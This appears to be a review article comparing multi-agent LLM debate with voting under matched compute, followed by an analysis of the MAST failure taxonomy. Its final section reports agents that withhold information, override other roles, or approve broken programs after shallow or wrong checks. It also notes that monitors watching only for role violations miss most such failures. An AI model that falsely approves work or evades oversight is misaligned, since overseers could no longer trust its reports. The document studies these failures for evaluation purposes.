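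Choi and colleagues also tried to steer the debate towards correct answers. In one version, the software freezes an agent's answer once it is correct. This raised Qwen's average accuracy in a five-round debate from 70.8% to 82.9%, well above that of the simple vote, but the method requires the answer key.

Two versions that could work in practice use the majority's answer as a stand-in for the right one. In the first, an agent keeps its answer if it matches the previous round's majority. In the second, an agent adopts the majority's answer with 30% probability. They scored 75.2% and 75.8%, above ordinary debate but below the vote's 76.9%. Both make a debate behave more like a vote, so these gains don't show that the discussion became more useful.

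### Replacing what the other agents write

Replacing the peers' arguments with something else measures their contribution more directly. In *The Cost of Consensus*, Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026) gave ten copies of a model three rounds to answer each question. In the debate condition, each agent read the other nine agents' answers and short explanations before revising its own answer. In the noise condition, each agent instead read explanations for unrelated problems. In the third, each agent saw only its own previous answer before revising it. All three conditions ended with a vote among the ten agents.

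The two tests were GSM-Hard, which replaces the numbers in GSM8K problems with larger and less typical ones, and MMLU-Hard, a selection of difficult multiple-choice questions in subjects such as college physics and accounting.

| Model and test | One agent, one pass | Debate | Unrelated messages | Own revision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, GSM-Hard | 25.6% | 58.8% | 63.2% | 61.0% |
| Ministral 3 8B, GSM-Hard | 24.7% | 20.7% | 31.3% | 48.3% |
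| Llama 3.1 8B, GSM-Hard | 19.7% | 39.3% | 40.3% | 41.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, MMLU-Hard | 57.3% | 60.7% | 65.0% | 66.7% |
| Ministral 3 8B, MMLU-Hard | 53.7% | 62.0% | 65.3% | 65.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, MMLU-Hard | 46.0% | 45.0% | 43.7% | 47.7% |

Bertalanič and Fortuna write that all the multi-round conditions beat a single pass. This is true for Qwen, but Ministral's debates on GSM-Hard and Llama's on MMLU-Hard did slightly worse than one agent answering once. Where debate did beat a single pass, the agents usually gained at least as much without reading any arguments about the question. Qwen's debates on GSM-Hard scored 33 percentage points higher than a single pass, but ten agents with two chances to revise could achieve that gain without talking to one another. Comparing debate only with a single pass would have made the gain appear to come from discussion.

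Revision must have contributed a lot to the gain, along with the final vote. On GSM-Hard, at least one of Qwen's ten first answers was right for only 39.7% of the problems, so no vote among those answers could have reached 61.0%. The benefit from revision seems to conflict with the poor record of self-correction. One possible reason revision helped is that the first prompt limited agents to four lines of reasoning. A single Qwen agent with more room and instructions to check its work scored 43.5% instead of 25.6%. The agents may therefore have used the later rounds for reasoning that the first prompt had discouraged.

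The result on unrelated messages is harder to interpret because the messages were coherent solutions to other problems, and agents may have picked up useful calculation steps or formatting from them. But Qwen did better on GSM-Hard after reading solutions to other problems than after reading solutions to the one it was solving, which doesn't fit well with the idea that the agents were learning from one another's arguments.

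Some of the differences are fragile. On MMLU-Hard, Qwen scored 66.7% when revising its own answers and 60.7% when debating, but Bertalanič and Fortuna tested this on 100 questions, run three times. When they raised the sampling temperature, which makes answers more random, revision scored 60.0% and debate 61.7%. Neither of Llama's differences between debate and revision was statistically significant. Qwen's results on GSM-Hard are more reliable because they cover 1,017 problems, but revision led debate by only 2.2 percentage points.

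Two smaller tests extended the comparison to other kinds of model. With Qwen2.5-32B on GSM-Hard, own revision again beat debate, 63.0% to 58.6%. Debate did better with Qwen3-8B, which reasons at length before answering. On MMLU-Hard, debate scored 90%, compared with 86% for a vote among the first answers and 87% for own revision. On GSM-Hard, debate scored 72% and the vote 73%. Each test had only 100 questions, so debate's four-question lead over the vote on MMLU-Hard is weak evidence that reasoning models debate better.

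### Right answers abandoned

Debate can make results worse if agents give up right answers too easily. The clearest case is Ministral on GSM-Hard, where agents with a right answer abandoned it 70% of the time after reading the others' work. In 100 cases, debate ended with a wrong answer, while having agents revise their own answers without debate ended with the right one. In 56 of those cases, most of the ten agents were right before the debate started, so a vote at that point would have given the right answer.

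Qwen's debates on MMLU-Hard had less dramatic effects, with agents abandoning 12.9% of their right answers and correcting 18.9% of their wrong ones. Bertalanič and Fortuna call this constructive because the correction rate is higher, and they attribute the lack of improvement to the final vote. But the agents started with more right answers than wrong ones. By the break-even rule for self-review, gains and losses at these rates cancel out at an accuracy of about 59%, almost exactly where Qwen's agents ended up.

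Bertalanič and Fortuna attribute much of the harm to conformity. In Qwen's debates on MMLU-Hard, 85.5% of agents gave their peers' most common answer from the previous round. But this figure includes agents that already held that answer, and agreement on this test was 87.2% before the agents had read each other's answers. A better sign of conformity is that agreement ended at 90.1% in the debates, compared with 81.7% when agents revised alone, even though the debating agents were less accurate.

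*Talk Isn't Always Cheap* (Wynn, Satija and Hadfield, 2025) studied conformity in groups of three models. The groups combined GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3.1 8B and the weaker Mistral 7B in ten ways, from three copies of one model to one of each. The study compared the accuracy of a vote before the debate with that of a vote after two rounds. Accuracy on CommonSenseQA fell in all ten groups, by between 0.8 and 8.0 percentage points. It fell in seven groups on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, and rose in six on GSM8K. Many of these changes are within the margin of error, but the consistent fall on CommonSenseQA is unlikely to be chance.

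Wynn and colleagues also tracked how individual agents changed their answers and found more changes from right to wrong than from wrong to right. Agents were most likely to abandon a right answer when no other agent agreed with it.

It can be reasonable for an agent to give way to a majority, since it has no confirmation that its own answer is right and being outnumbered is normally a good reason to reconsider. But copies of a model tend to make the same mistakes, so two identical peers that agree may provide no more evidence than one.

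Wynn and colleagues prompted agents with a payoff of one for a correct answer and zero otherwise, and told them to maximise the total. The agents still abandoned right answers about as often as before, and in many cases more often.

Longer discussion doesn't seem to help either. Kaesberg and colleagues ran experiments on StrategyQA, a set of questions that need several steps of reasoning. Adding agents tended to raise accuracy slightly, but adding rounds of discussion before the vote tended to lower it. They got better results with two methods that protected the agents' independence. Having every agent write a first draft before reading the others' improved performance by up to 3.3%, and letting agents refine their answers with restricted communication improved it by up to 7.4%.

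### Teams of different models

If copies of one model make the same mistakes, a natural remedy is to use different models. In Wynn and colleagues' experiments, a group with one of each model improved during debate from 57.8% to 63.4% on MMLU and from 86.8% to 90.2% on GSM8K. But GPT-4o-mini, the strongest member, scored 82.6% on MMLU and 93.2% on GSM8K alone, so users would have done better to ask only that model. A group with two copies of GPT-4o-mini and one of Mistral 7B scored slightly lower after debate than before on all three tests.

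Bertalanič and Fortuna found one large gain from debate. A team of five Llama and five Ministral agents scored 62.0% on GSM-Hard after debating and 50.0% when the agents revised alone. Debates among copies of just one of these models had scored only 39.3% and 20.7%. On MMLU-Hard, the same mixed team scored 48.0% with debate and 54.5% without it. A team of Qwen and Llama agents did worse than a team of Qwen agents on both tests, whether or not they debated. These are single runs on 100 questions, so the gain needs repeating, but it is too large to dismiss as ordinary noise. Mixing models evidently can make debate useful, but the results give little guidance on which models to mix or for which tasks.

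### Passing on only the disagreements

Another remedy is to control what the agents read. If three agents give the same wrong answer and one gives the right answer, ordinary debate shows every agent three versions of the mistake. *Hear Both Sides* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) adds a filter, a language model that picks the answers that differ most from one another and from the majority. The software passes those answers to the agents unchanged, along with the majority answer and the model's uncertainty about each answer.

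With four agents, this method beat a vote among the first answers for all four models tested, which had between 1.5 and 8 billion parameters. Its average lead over six tests ranged from 1.1 to 5.9 percentage points, depending on the model. None of the usable versions in Choi and colleagues' experiments did as well.

The comparison, however, gives debate two advantages. Four agents that answer and then debate for two rounds produce twelve answers, excluding the filtering step, while the vote used only four. Nguyen and colleagues also reported the better of the two rounds for each debate method, and a real user could not know which round was better.

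The filter's contribution is also unclear. On arithmetic, the full method raised the smallest model's score from 63.7% with ordinary debate to 74.7%, but the filter let through an average of 3.7 of the four messages. Merely showing agents the uncertainty scores raised the score to 69.7%, and merely showing them the majority's answer raised it to 68.0%. The choice of messages seemed to matter more for Qwen2.5-3B, a somewhat larger model. It scored 79.7% on arithmetic when the filter kept disagreeing answers and 73.0% when it kept similar ones, although scores varied by several points between runs.

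Choi and colleagues improved debate by giving the majority more influence, while Nguyen and colleagues improved it partly by removing repeated majority answers. Since these opposing changes both beat ordinary debate, that may be too easy a test. A new design should also have to beat a simple vote over the same number of answers.

### Debating only the uncertain questions

A third remedy is to debate only when a vote gives no clear answer. Hu, Shen and Lakshmipathi (2026), in *Statistical Scouting Finds Debate-Safe but Not Debate-Useful Cases*, tested this on MuSiQue, a set of questions that require combining facts from several passages. For each of 300 questions, they took a vote among three answers and ran a debate between two agents, with a moderator giving the final answer.

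With Llama 3.1 8B, the vote was right on 40.3% of questions and the debate on 43.7%. At least one of them was right on 56.0%, so a system that always knew which method to use would gain more than 12 percentage points. Disagreement among the three votes was a useful guide to when debate was safe:

| The three votes | Questions | Debate fixed the vote's answer | Debate spoiled the vote's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
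| All the same | 127 | 17 | 18 |
| Two against one | 99 | 14 | 17 |
| All different | 74 | 16 | 2 |

When all three votes differed, debate did far more good than harm, partly because there was no majority and the vote was right on only 16% of these questions. Hu and colleagues did not test whether a few more independent answers would have helped as much.

Debating only these questions raised Llama's score to 45.0%, 1.3 percentage points higher than debating every question. With Ministral 3 8B, the same rule beat the best single method by 1.7 points. Neither gain was statistically significant. The rule can't achieve much more, because at least two votes agreed on 31 of the 47 questions where debate corrected Llama's answer. Across all questions with such agreement, debate turned slightly more correct answers wrong than it corrected, and the votes didn't predict which would happen.

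Hu and colleagues tried to identify which of Llama's unanimous answers were wrong by asking it to give one reason each answer might be wrong, and then to keep or change the answer. Llama changed all 127 answers, including the 66 that were right. The wording of the request may have encouraged the changes, but because Llama responded the same way every time, its responses can't be used to decide when a debate is worthwhile.

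Debate also used far more text in the cases where it helped. Both methods were allowed up to 960 tokens per question, but Llama typically used 518 in a debate and only 26 in total across its three votes. Some of debate's advantage on the hard questions may therefore come from using more text to reason.

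## Multi-agent gains when computing budgets are matched

Comparing a team of agents with one quick answer mixes the effect of communication with the effect of extra computing, because the team also makes more attempts and writes more reasoning.

In *PACE*, Sajjadi Mohammadabadi proposes a rule for reading such comparisons. Readers can credit a team with a gain over a single-agent method only if that method used at least as much of the matched resource, such as tokens, calls or money. They can rule out a gain if a single-agent method did at least as well while using no more than the team. In Choi and colleagues' experiments, voting never used more than debate, because each debate began with the same five answers that were put to the vote.

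### Nine studies with a stronger baseline

Sajjadi Mohammadabadi applied the rule to nine published studies, which tested 516 team set-ups. Five of the studies report scores for both one quick answer and a sampled baseline, usually a vote among several answers, giving 318 paired comparisons. The team beat the quick answer in 123 comparisons, but in 53 of those it did not beat the sampled baseline.

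Only 15 of the 53 lost leads were originally large enough to be distinguished from chance. The other 70 leads survived, but the sampled baselines were not guaranteed to use as many tokens as the teams, so extra computing may still explain some of those leads.

Across all 474 comparisons with a sampled or budget-matched baseline, multi-agent teams scored 4.2 percentage points lower than the baseline on average and failed to beat it in 74%. The comparisons came from eight studies, and teams scored lower on average in each. In a ninth study, which compared methods at roughly equal cost, teams scored 2.0 points higher.

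These averages describe the nine studies, not multi-agent systems in general. Six of the nine are sceptical audits of earlier claims, and results can depend on who runs the comparison. One method for designing teams led its baselines by 8.9 points in the paper that introduced it but trailed by 2.4 points in a later audit. The teams also averaged 3.2 points less than one quick answer, so the collection includes many that did badly by any standard. In the only two studies that explicitly matched a resource, the deficit was just 1.2 points. The evidence that teams gain little when computing budgets are matched is therefore stronger than the evidence that teamwork does harm.

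### What a debate costs

To match a debate with a vote, an experimenter needs to know how many independent answers the debate's budget would buy. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi counts the tokens as follows:

k = KT + (T − 1)K(K − 1)r.

Here k is the number of independent answers that together use as many tokens as the debate, K is the number of agents, and T is the number of rounds, including the opening round in which the agents answer alone. The variable r is the share of a single answer's tokens that the model generates, with the prompt making up the rest.

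Each of the K agents makes one call per round, for a total of KT calls over T rounds. In every round after the first, each agent also reads messages from the other K − 1 agents. A message adds its own text but doesn't repeat the prompt, so reading it takes a fraction r of the compute needed for a full answer.

With five agents, two rounds and r = 0.5, a debate makes 10 calls that each generate an answer, and the reading takes as much compute as 1 × 5 × 4 × 0.5 = 10 more answers. The debate therefore uses as much compute as 20 independent answers. A third round raises the total to 35, or to 52.5 if the agents reread the whole discussion each time instead of only the latest messages.

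Matching the number of calls or answers therefore favours debate. Huang and colleagues compared a vote over six answers with a debate in which three agents each answered and then revised once. By this formula, with r = 0.5, the debate's computing budget would have allowed a vote over nine answers, but a vote over six still beat the debate.

The formula assigns the same amount of computation to reading a token as to writing one. Reading is usually faster, so a debate looks less demanding if the budget is measured in time.

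### When agents all see the same material

Sajjadi Mohammadabadi also proves that agents who all see the same material cannot add information by talking. Each message depends only on what its sender has seen and on chance, and chance reveals nothing about the answer. Let Y be the right answer, S the shared material, X₁ to X_K whatever each agent alone has seen, and H the transcript of the discussion. Write I(Y; X | S) for the information that X provides about Y to someone who already has S. The result is then

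if I(Y; X₁, …, X_K | S) = 0, then I(Y; H | S) = 0.

The theorem applies to an ideal reader who draws every possible conclusion from the material. A real model can miss a step that another agent's message spells out, so exchanging messages may still be a good use of computing. The theorem therefore does not predict whether debate or voting performs better on the same computing budget.

Sajjadi Mohammadabadi compared debate with voting on 250 MMLU-Pro questions. Five copies of Llama 3.1 8B debating for three rounds scored 56.7% and used about 19,600 tokens per question, while a vote among 16 answers scored 58.1% with about 14,000. The estimated effect of debate relative to voting ranged from a loss of 6.5 points to a gain of 3.5, so the test doesn't exclude a modest benefit. In a placebo version of the debate, agents read messages about other questions, cut or repeated to the same length, and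 scored 55.0%.

Debate did increase how often all five agents agreed on the same wrong answer, from 2.4% of the questions with five independent answers to 16.4%. Anyone who treats unanimity as a sign of reliability would therefore be misled more often after a debate.

### Evidence split among agents

Communication can help more when agents hold different evidence. Suppose three agents each see a different coin and must decide whether the total number of heads is odd. One or two agents can only guess, but all three can work out the answer by sharing what they see.

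Sajjadi Mohammadabadi built a 200-problem test of this kind, called a hidden profile. In each problem, five agents choose among four candidates. All of them see four criteria that favour the wrong candidate, and each also sees two of six further criteria that favour the right one.

| Method | Correct |
|---|---|
| One agent with all the evidence | 92.5% |
| Split evidence, debate with unrelated messages | 24.8% |
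| Split evidence, debate | 18.2% |
| Split evidence, vote among 5 answers | 7.7% |
| Split evidence, vote among 30 answers | 1.0% |

Debate beat the 30-answer vote by 17 points while using nearly the same number of tokens. But agents did even better in a placebo debate, where they read messages about other problems, so the gain is not clear evidence that sharing information helped. Neither kind of debate beat random guessing, which gets 25%.

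The shared criteria explain the strange ranking. In the logs, 78.7% of first answers named the wrong candidate, so adding votes made the majority more likely to pick that candidate. Anything that disrupted the agents' agreement raised their score towards chance. When an agent and its four peers all named the wrong candidate, the agent changed its answer 4.4% of the time in the real debate and 63.0% of the time after unrelated messages. All five agents mentioned all their private criteria in only 6.0% of problems.

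The placebo was imperfect because it used 48% more tokens and its messages were not wholly irrelevant, since the same four candidate names appeared in every problem. Still, the 92.5% score shows that Llama could solve these problems with the evidence in one place, and its agents failed to bring that evidence together. DeepSeek-R1 14B, a reasoning model, solved all 50 problems in a set with the full evidence and none with the evidence split. It put 94% of its text into private reasoning.

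### Equal thinking on multi-step questions

Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, gave a single agent and five kinds of team the same number of thinking tokens, the tokens a model spends on reasoning before it answers. The teams included one that debated, one whose agents had assigned roles such as fact extractor and sceptic, and one whose agents worked in sequence, each handling one step of a plan. The questions came from MuSiQue and FRAMES, which both require combining several facts.

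With 500 thinking tokens, the single agent averaged 39.0% across four models, debate 38.0% and the sequential team 37.6%. Teams did better with 100 tokens, where debate averaged 37.0% and the single agent 29.0%, but that budget left hardly any room for useful reasoning. At every larger budget, the single agent was the best system or statistically indistinguishable from it. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi puts the single agent's lead at only 0.7 points over 96 comparisons, which is closer to a tie than the paper's title suggests.

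The budgets were controlled better for some models than for others. With a 500-token budget, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 60.0% on FRAMES as a single agent and 66.0% both in debate and as a sequential team. Tran and Kiela found that the visible reasoning from a single Gemini call levelled off well below the requested budget, while a team's multiple calls produced more. The Gemini teams may therefore have done more reasoning than the single agent, even though their nominal budgets were equal.

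Tran and Kiela also give a theoretical reason to expect a single agent to do well. A message between agents is derived from the sender's context, and processing that context can't add information about the answer. A single agent with the full context should therefore do at least as well as a team, provided that it uses the context perfectly. Models often overlook material in long or noisy prompts, so the argument still allows a team to do better on such prompts by giving each agent a shorter and cleaner task.

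### Teams designed by software

Some systems use a model or a search program to design the team. *The Illusion of Multi-Agent Advantage* (Jwalapuram, Lin and colleagues, 2026) compared six such systems with a vote among five answers, using science questions, difficult mathematics, software repairs and web research. The vote usually did better, often at less than a tenth of the cost. The main exception was mathematics, where GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro gained from teams.

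Many of the components that these systems added did little:

- In DyLAN, which selects agents with specialist roles, the agents agreed unanimously at once in about 70% of cases with GPT-4o and more than 90% with GPT-5. Replacing the specialists with generic assistants changed accuracy from 53.4% to 54.4%.
- AFlow searches for a good workflow. Of 14 final designs, seven merely ran one prompt three times and combined the answers, and four of those seven did worse than the five-answer vote.
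- MAS-Zero uses a verifier to choose among four standard methods and five rounds of newly designed teams. Fewer than 15% of its choices came from the later rounds, although the system had paid for all of them.

Jwalapuram and colleagues attribute the last result to the verifier's bias towards whatever comes first in its prompt. They may be right, but the early entries were also established methods, so the verifier may sometimes have chosen them for good reason.

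They then built a task that suits a team of agents. Each of its 588 problems contains tables of share prices and several investors' trades, and asks which investor could reach a profit or loss target first or last. Their multi-agent system used one agent to parse the problem, and separate agents to find the prices and do the calculations for each investor. With GPT-5, it scored 96.5%, compared with 57.0% for the vote, with a similar computing budget. The gain with GPT-OSS-120B was smaller, from 26.1% to 36.1%, and there was no gain with GPT-4o.

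The team's lead with GPT-5 is large, but conversation between the agents contributed little to it. An ordinary Python program assigned the work, kept each investor's data separate and picked the winner, while the vote had no such program. The result is good evidence that dividing a long problem into short pieces helps, which is consistent with Tran and Kiela's argument. It doesn't show how much the agents added beyond what one model could have done with the same program.

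### When the single agent is already good

The benefit of a team may also depend on how well one agent does alone. In *Capable language models can outgrow the benefits of collaboration*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026) tested nine models on multi-step tasks that require tools, comparing a single agent with four kinds of team. In some teams, an orchestrator assigned the work and combined the results, while in others the agents discussed the task or worked separately. This table uses average scores from an earlier version of the study, *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025), and some of the lowest scores were calculated from rounded percentages.

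| Task | Single agent | Best kind of team | Worst kind of team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web research | 31.8% | 34.7% | about 21% |
| Command-line tasks | 34.4% | 35.0% | 27.8% |
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | 63.1% | about 55% |
| Software repairs | 52.2% | 51.1% | 44.4% |
| Planning in Minecraft | 56.8% | 34.6% | 17.0% |
| Office tasks | 62.9% | 66.4% | about 56% |

Kim and colleagues estimate that extra agents stop helping once a single agent succeeds on about 45% of tasks. In their regression, the effect of adding agents is proportional to 0.040 − 0.236P, where P is the single agent's score in standardised units. The effect is zero at P = 0.17, which corresponds to a success rate of about 45%.

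The location of that threshold is uncertain. The confidence interval for the 0.040 runs from −0.074 to 0.155, and the −0.236 is not statistically significant after a correction for having only six benchmarks. The rule correctly predicted whether the best team would beat the single agent in 15 of 16 combinations of model and task, but each combination had only 20 tasks. Kim and colleagues call it a practical selection rule, not a universal principle.

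The structure of the task could also explain the largest effects. Agents can study a financial question's news, company filings and operations at the same time. Making an item in Minecraft takes a few steps in a fixed order, and the teams wasted effort on separate agents for looking up the recipe and checking the inventory. But the single agent also scored lower on finance than on Minecraft planning, so we can't separate the effects of its score and the task's structure using these two cases alone.

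Kim and colleagues write that they matched total reasoning tokens, but they also report that teams used 1.6 to 6.2 times as many tokens as a single agent, so the budgets may not have been equal. Their study also has no voting baseline. In the teams of independent agents, the software joined the agents' outputs without comparing them, which may explain why those teams did so badly on several tasks.

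Yang and Shi (2026), in *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?*, tested the 45% rule on simulated customer service for an airline, a shop and a telecoms company. An orchestrator talked to the customer, a second agent handled the database and a third advised on company policy. With a cap on the total tokens the agents wrote, the team did worse than a single agent in 12 of 13 valid combinations of model and company, and tied in the other. The team scored 13 and 22 points lower than the single agent in the two cases where the rule predicted a gain. The policy adviser did not measurably reduce wrongful changes to the database, though it might have been expected to prevent them.

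The team had a design fault, however. The orchestrator made plans without seeing the descriptions of the database tools, and the database agent did not make about three quarters of the changes exactly as the orchestrator ordered. Yang and Shi had registered their study plan in advance and disclosed the fault, but did not rerun the main experiment with a corrected team. Their results show that teamwork doesn't always help even when a single agent is weak, but a better-built team might have done much better.

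### A study in which teams beat the vote

The ninth study in the PACE audit, *Multi-Agent Reasoning Improves Compute Efficiency* (Wunderlich, Kaesberg and colleagues, 2026), reached the opposite conclusion from most of the others. It tested voting, debate and mixture-of-agents on 1,000 MMLU-Pro questions. In a mixture-of-agents, several copies of a model answer independently, copies in the next layer read those answers and write improved ones, and a final copy merges the results.

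A single answer from Llama 3.1 70B scored 64.3%, and the best vote scored 68.7%. With roughly equal compute, the best debate scored 70.0% and the best mixture-of-agents 71.4%, which were 1.3 and 2.7 points above the vote.

Wunderlich and colleagues measured computing budgets by estimated running time, not by token count. The formulas they used imply that writing a token takes about twelve times as long as reading one. The best debate had four agents and two rounds. It is equivalent to 14 independent answers by the token formula if r = 0.5, but to only about nine by estimated time. However, voting levelled off at about ten answers, so a larger budget for the vote would probably not have closed the gap.

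Chance may explain more of the gain. Wunderlich and colleagues tried 34 settings, most of them for debate or mixture-of-agents, then compared each method's best setting on the same questions they had used to choose it. A method with more settings has more chances of a lucky score. In a simulation by Sajjadi Mohammadabadi with 20 team designs and no real gain to find, ignoring the search for the best design produced a false success 24.6% of the time, compared with 2.0% when the analysis allowed for it. Debate leads by only 13 questions, and each score has a margin of error of about three points. The case for mixture-of-agents is stronger, because several neighbouring settings also did well and the pattern recurred on a second set of tests.

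The type of model could matter too. These Llama models have no special training in long reasoning, so rewriting one another's drafts may provide some of the deliberation that a reasoning model does alone. But this can't be the whole explanation, because in Sajjadi Mohammadabadi's experiment, which used the small Llama on the same benchmark, mixture-of-agents scored 7.2 points below a vote that used the same amount of compute.

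That mixture had only two layers, and the two studies also used different rules for reading answers. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi counted a response without a readable answer as wrong, while Wunderlich and colleagues took whichever option the model rated most likely. An unreadable response removes only one ballot from a vote, but it can leave a mixture without a final answer. Nobody has rerun either experiment under the other's rules, so how much this difference contributed is unknown.

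Wunderlich and colleagues also varied the size of the models within the mixture. When the large Llama wrote the drafts and the small one merged them, the score fell only from 71.4% to 69.6%. When the small model wrote the drafts and the large one merged them, it fell to 52.9%. The large model did better answering alone (64.3%) than merging the small model's drafts.

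## What records of failed runs show about ignored roles

A low score shows that a team of agents did badly, but not whether its reviewer checked anything. To find that out, someone has to read the record of the run, which contains the agents' messages, tool calls and program outputs in order. Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) read such records for *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* and sorted the failures into 14 types. Several later studies use their scheme, the Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy (MAST).

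### How the list came about

Cemri and colleagues built their list of failures from the runs they studied. Annotators read more than 150 runs of five systems, wrote down whatever went wrong and grouped similar notes, which took each annotator more than 20 hours. Two of the systems, ChatDev and MetaGPT, simulate software companies. In HyperAgent, a planner directs agents that search, edit and run code. In AppWorld, a supervisor directs agents that each operate one app, such as Gmail or Spotify. The fifth, AG2, is a toolkit for building conversations between agents, which the researchers used for maths problems.

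Three annotators then separately labelled five runs using a draft of the list. They agreed only slightly more than chance, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.24 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). After they rewrote, merged and split the definitions, kappa rose to 0.92 and 0.84 on two new sets of five runs. It was 0.79 on Magentic-One and OpenManus, two systems not used to build the list. So people who have worked on the definitions together can apply them consistently, but outsiders might not do as well, since these annotators agreed so little at first.

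OpenAI's o1 model then did much of the labelling. With the definitions and some worked examples in its prompt, o1 matched the human labels 94% of the time, with a kappa of 0.77. It found 77% of the failures that the annotators had marked, and they had marked 83% of the failures it reported. These figures imply that o1 reported a failure in about 3% of the cases where the annotators had marked none. Such false alarms hardly affect the counts for common types, but they could make up much of the count for a type that occurs in only a few runs in a hundred. The check was also small, with five runs and 14 yes-or-no judgments per run, so 94% agreement means about four mistakes in 70 judgments.

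Cemri and colleagues published three counts as their collection grew from more than 150 runs to more than 200 and then more than 1,600. A model labelled the largest collection, and people labelled only 19 runs as a check.

| Failure type | March 2025 | April 2025 | October 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **System design** | **37.2%** | **41.8%** | **44.2%** |
| Disobeying the task specification | 15.2% | 11.0% | 11.8% |
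| Disobeying the role specification | 1.6% | 0.5% | 1.5% |
| Repeating steps | 11.5% | 17.1% | 15.7% |
| Losing the conversation history | 2.4% | 3.3% | 2.8% |
| Not recognising when to stop | 6.5% | 9.8% | 12.4% |
| **Misalignment between agents** | **31.4%** | **36.9%** | **32.3%** |
| Restarting the conversation | 5.5% | 2.3% | 2.2% |
| Not asking for clarification | 2.1% | 11.7% | 6.8% |
| Drifting off the task | 5.5% | 7.2% | 7.4% |
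| Withholding information | 6.0% | 1.7% | 0.8% |
| Ignoring another agent's input | 4.7% | 0.2% | 1.9% |
| Acting against one's own reasoning | 7.6% | 14.0% | 13.2% |
| **Task verification** | **31.4%** | **21.3%** | **23.5%** |
| Stopping too early | 8.6% | 7.8% | 6.2% |
| Missing or incomplete verification | 9.2% | 6.8% | 8.2% |
| Incorrect verification | 13.6% | 6.7% | 9.1% |

The percentages are shares of all labelled failures, and one run can contain several failures, so a type with a 10% share may occur in far more than 10% of runs.

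Some shares changed sharply. Withholding information fell from 6.0% to 0.8%, and ignoring another agent's input fell from 4.7% to 0.2%, then rose to 1.9%. Both the runs and the labelling changed between counts, so these shares are not stable properties of multi-agent systems. Later papers also quote different counts. For example, *Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) still gives the April totals for the three groups.

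### Five ways to neglect a role

An agent disobeys its role specification when it does another agent's job or breaks the limits of its own. In some ChatDev runs, the agent playing the chief product officer took over from the chief executive, setting the product vision and making the final decisions alone.

Withholding information is harder to spot, because each message can look reasonable. In one AppWorld run, the supervisor told the phone agent to log in with an email address and a password. The phone agent opened the app's documentation, which gives the phone number as the username, but it tried the email address and the login failed. It then asked the supervisor for the correct login details without mentioning that the username should be a phone number. The supervisor didn't ask for more information, and the logins kept failing.

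An agent can also receive useful input and disregard it. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a forecasting question on which a correct minority view disappeared once the agents began to criticise one another's answers, and classes this as one of MAST's communication failures. Another case, in which the agents settled on a midpoint between their forecasts, was harder to classify because no single MAST type fitted.

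Missing or incomplete verification includes checks too shallow to matter. One chess program passed every round of ChatDev's review although it accepted illegal moves. The verifier had checked things like whether the code compiled and had comments, but not whether the program followed the rules of chess. The forecasting study found a similar problem in a team whose agents worked in sequence. The later agents gave a confident probability without checking that the earlier ones had found any real evidence.

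In incorrect verification, a reviewer checks the work but reaches the wrong verdict. This can be hard to distinguish from incomplete verification. Cemri and colleagues also found a Tic-Tac-Toe game that declared the wrong winner. The verification was incomplete if a reviewer approved the game without playing it to the end, but incorrect if the reviewer examined the rule for winning and judged it correct. The combined count of the two types is therefore more reliable than the separate counts.

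### What the 1.5% figure means

Open disobedience of a role made up 1.5% of labelled failures in the October count, while missing verification made up 8.2% and incorrect verification 9.1%. In all three counts, role disobedience made up at most 1.6% of failures, and each kind of verification failure was at least five times as common.

The figure also appears in *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (Jha, Arora and colleagues, 2026), which presents the October percentages as rates in its own runs of an agent that diagnoses computer outages. The percentages are probably reprinted from MAST, and they are almost certainly not independent confirmation. All 14 match the October figures, and the agent worked alone, so it had no other agent whose input it could ignore.

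An average over many systems also hides large differences between models. Weak models evidently do abandon their roles openly and often. Cemri and colleagues' annotator found role disobedience in 45 of 100 runs when ChatDev used CodeLlama, an older programming model, and in 4 of 100 when it used a Qwen model.

Agents can fail at their jobs without openly disobeying their role prompts. A reviewer that writes what looks like a review but approves a broken program has followed its prompt on the surface, and MAST classifies this as a verification failure. Missing and incorrect verification together account for 17.3% of labelled failures, more than eleven times the share of open disobedience. A monitor that looks only for agents stepping outside their roles would miss most of these failures.

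The 17.3% doesn't measure how badly verifiers perform. Some of the systems had no dedicated verifier, so their verification failures can't be failures of that role. Cemri and colleagues also attribute an error to the stage where it arose, even if a verifier later approved it, so the verification types may leave out many wrong approvals. Calculating a false-accept rate would require a count of all the failing work that a verifier saw, which these percentages don't provide.

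### Rewriting the roles and adding a check

To see how such failures could be repaired, Cemri and colleagues first tested whether clearer requests would help. They asked ChatDev for a standard Wordle game with a daily five-letter word, and it wrote a program with a small fixed word list. When they specified that the game must not use a fixed list and must choose a new word each day, ChatDev still used a fixed list, and the new program had additional errors. They blame the design of the team, although one game can't rule out a limitation of the model.

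Next they changed ChatDev itself and kept the model and the users' requests the same. The test consisted of 32 small programming projects.

- Clearer role descriptions raised the success rate by 9.4 percentage points, or three projects.
- A new verification step, which compared the program with the overall aims of the task, raised it by 15.6 points, or five projects.

The second result suggests that a checker does better when it is told to check for what the user wanted as well as for tidy code, but the evidence is thin. Suppose the new version solved five more projects and lost none. If the change had no real effect, five differences would still all point the same way one time in 16, and three would do so one time in four. Cemri and colleagues call the improvements from their interventions statistically significant, but ChatDev's results on these 32 projects would not reach the usual threshold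 for significance on their own.

The extra step also gave the team more model calls, and nobody tested whether another attempt at the program would have helped as much. This objection applies less to the rewritten role descriptions, which show that the wording of a role can matter. That is consistent with the drop in quality when ChatDev's developers deleted the role descriptions.

Cemri and colleagues cautioned that performance improved only slightly on tasks the systems already did well and remained low on the others. In a later post about their automatic annotator, Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) report that using failure labels to guide repairs improved performance by up to 53%. That figure is the best case, so it gives little idea of what a typical developer could expect.

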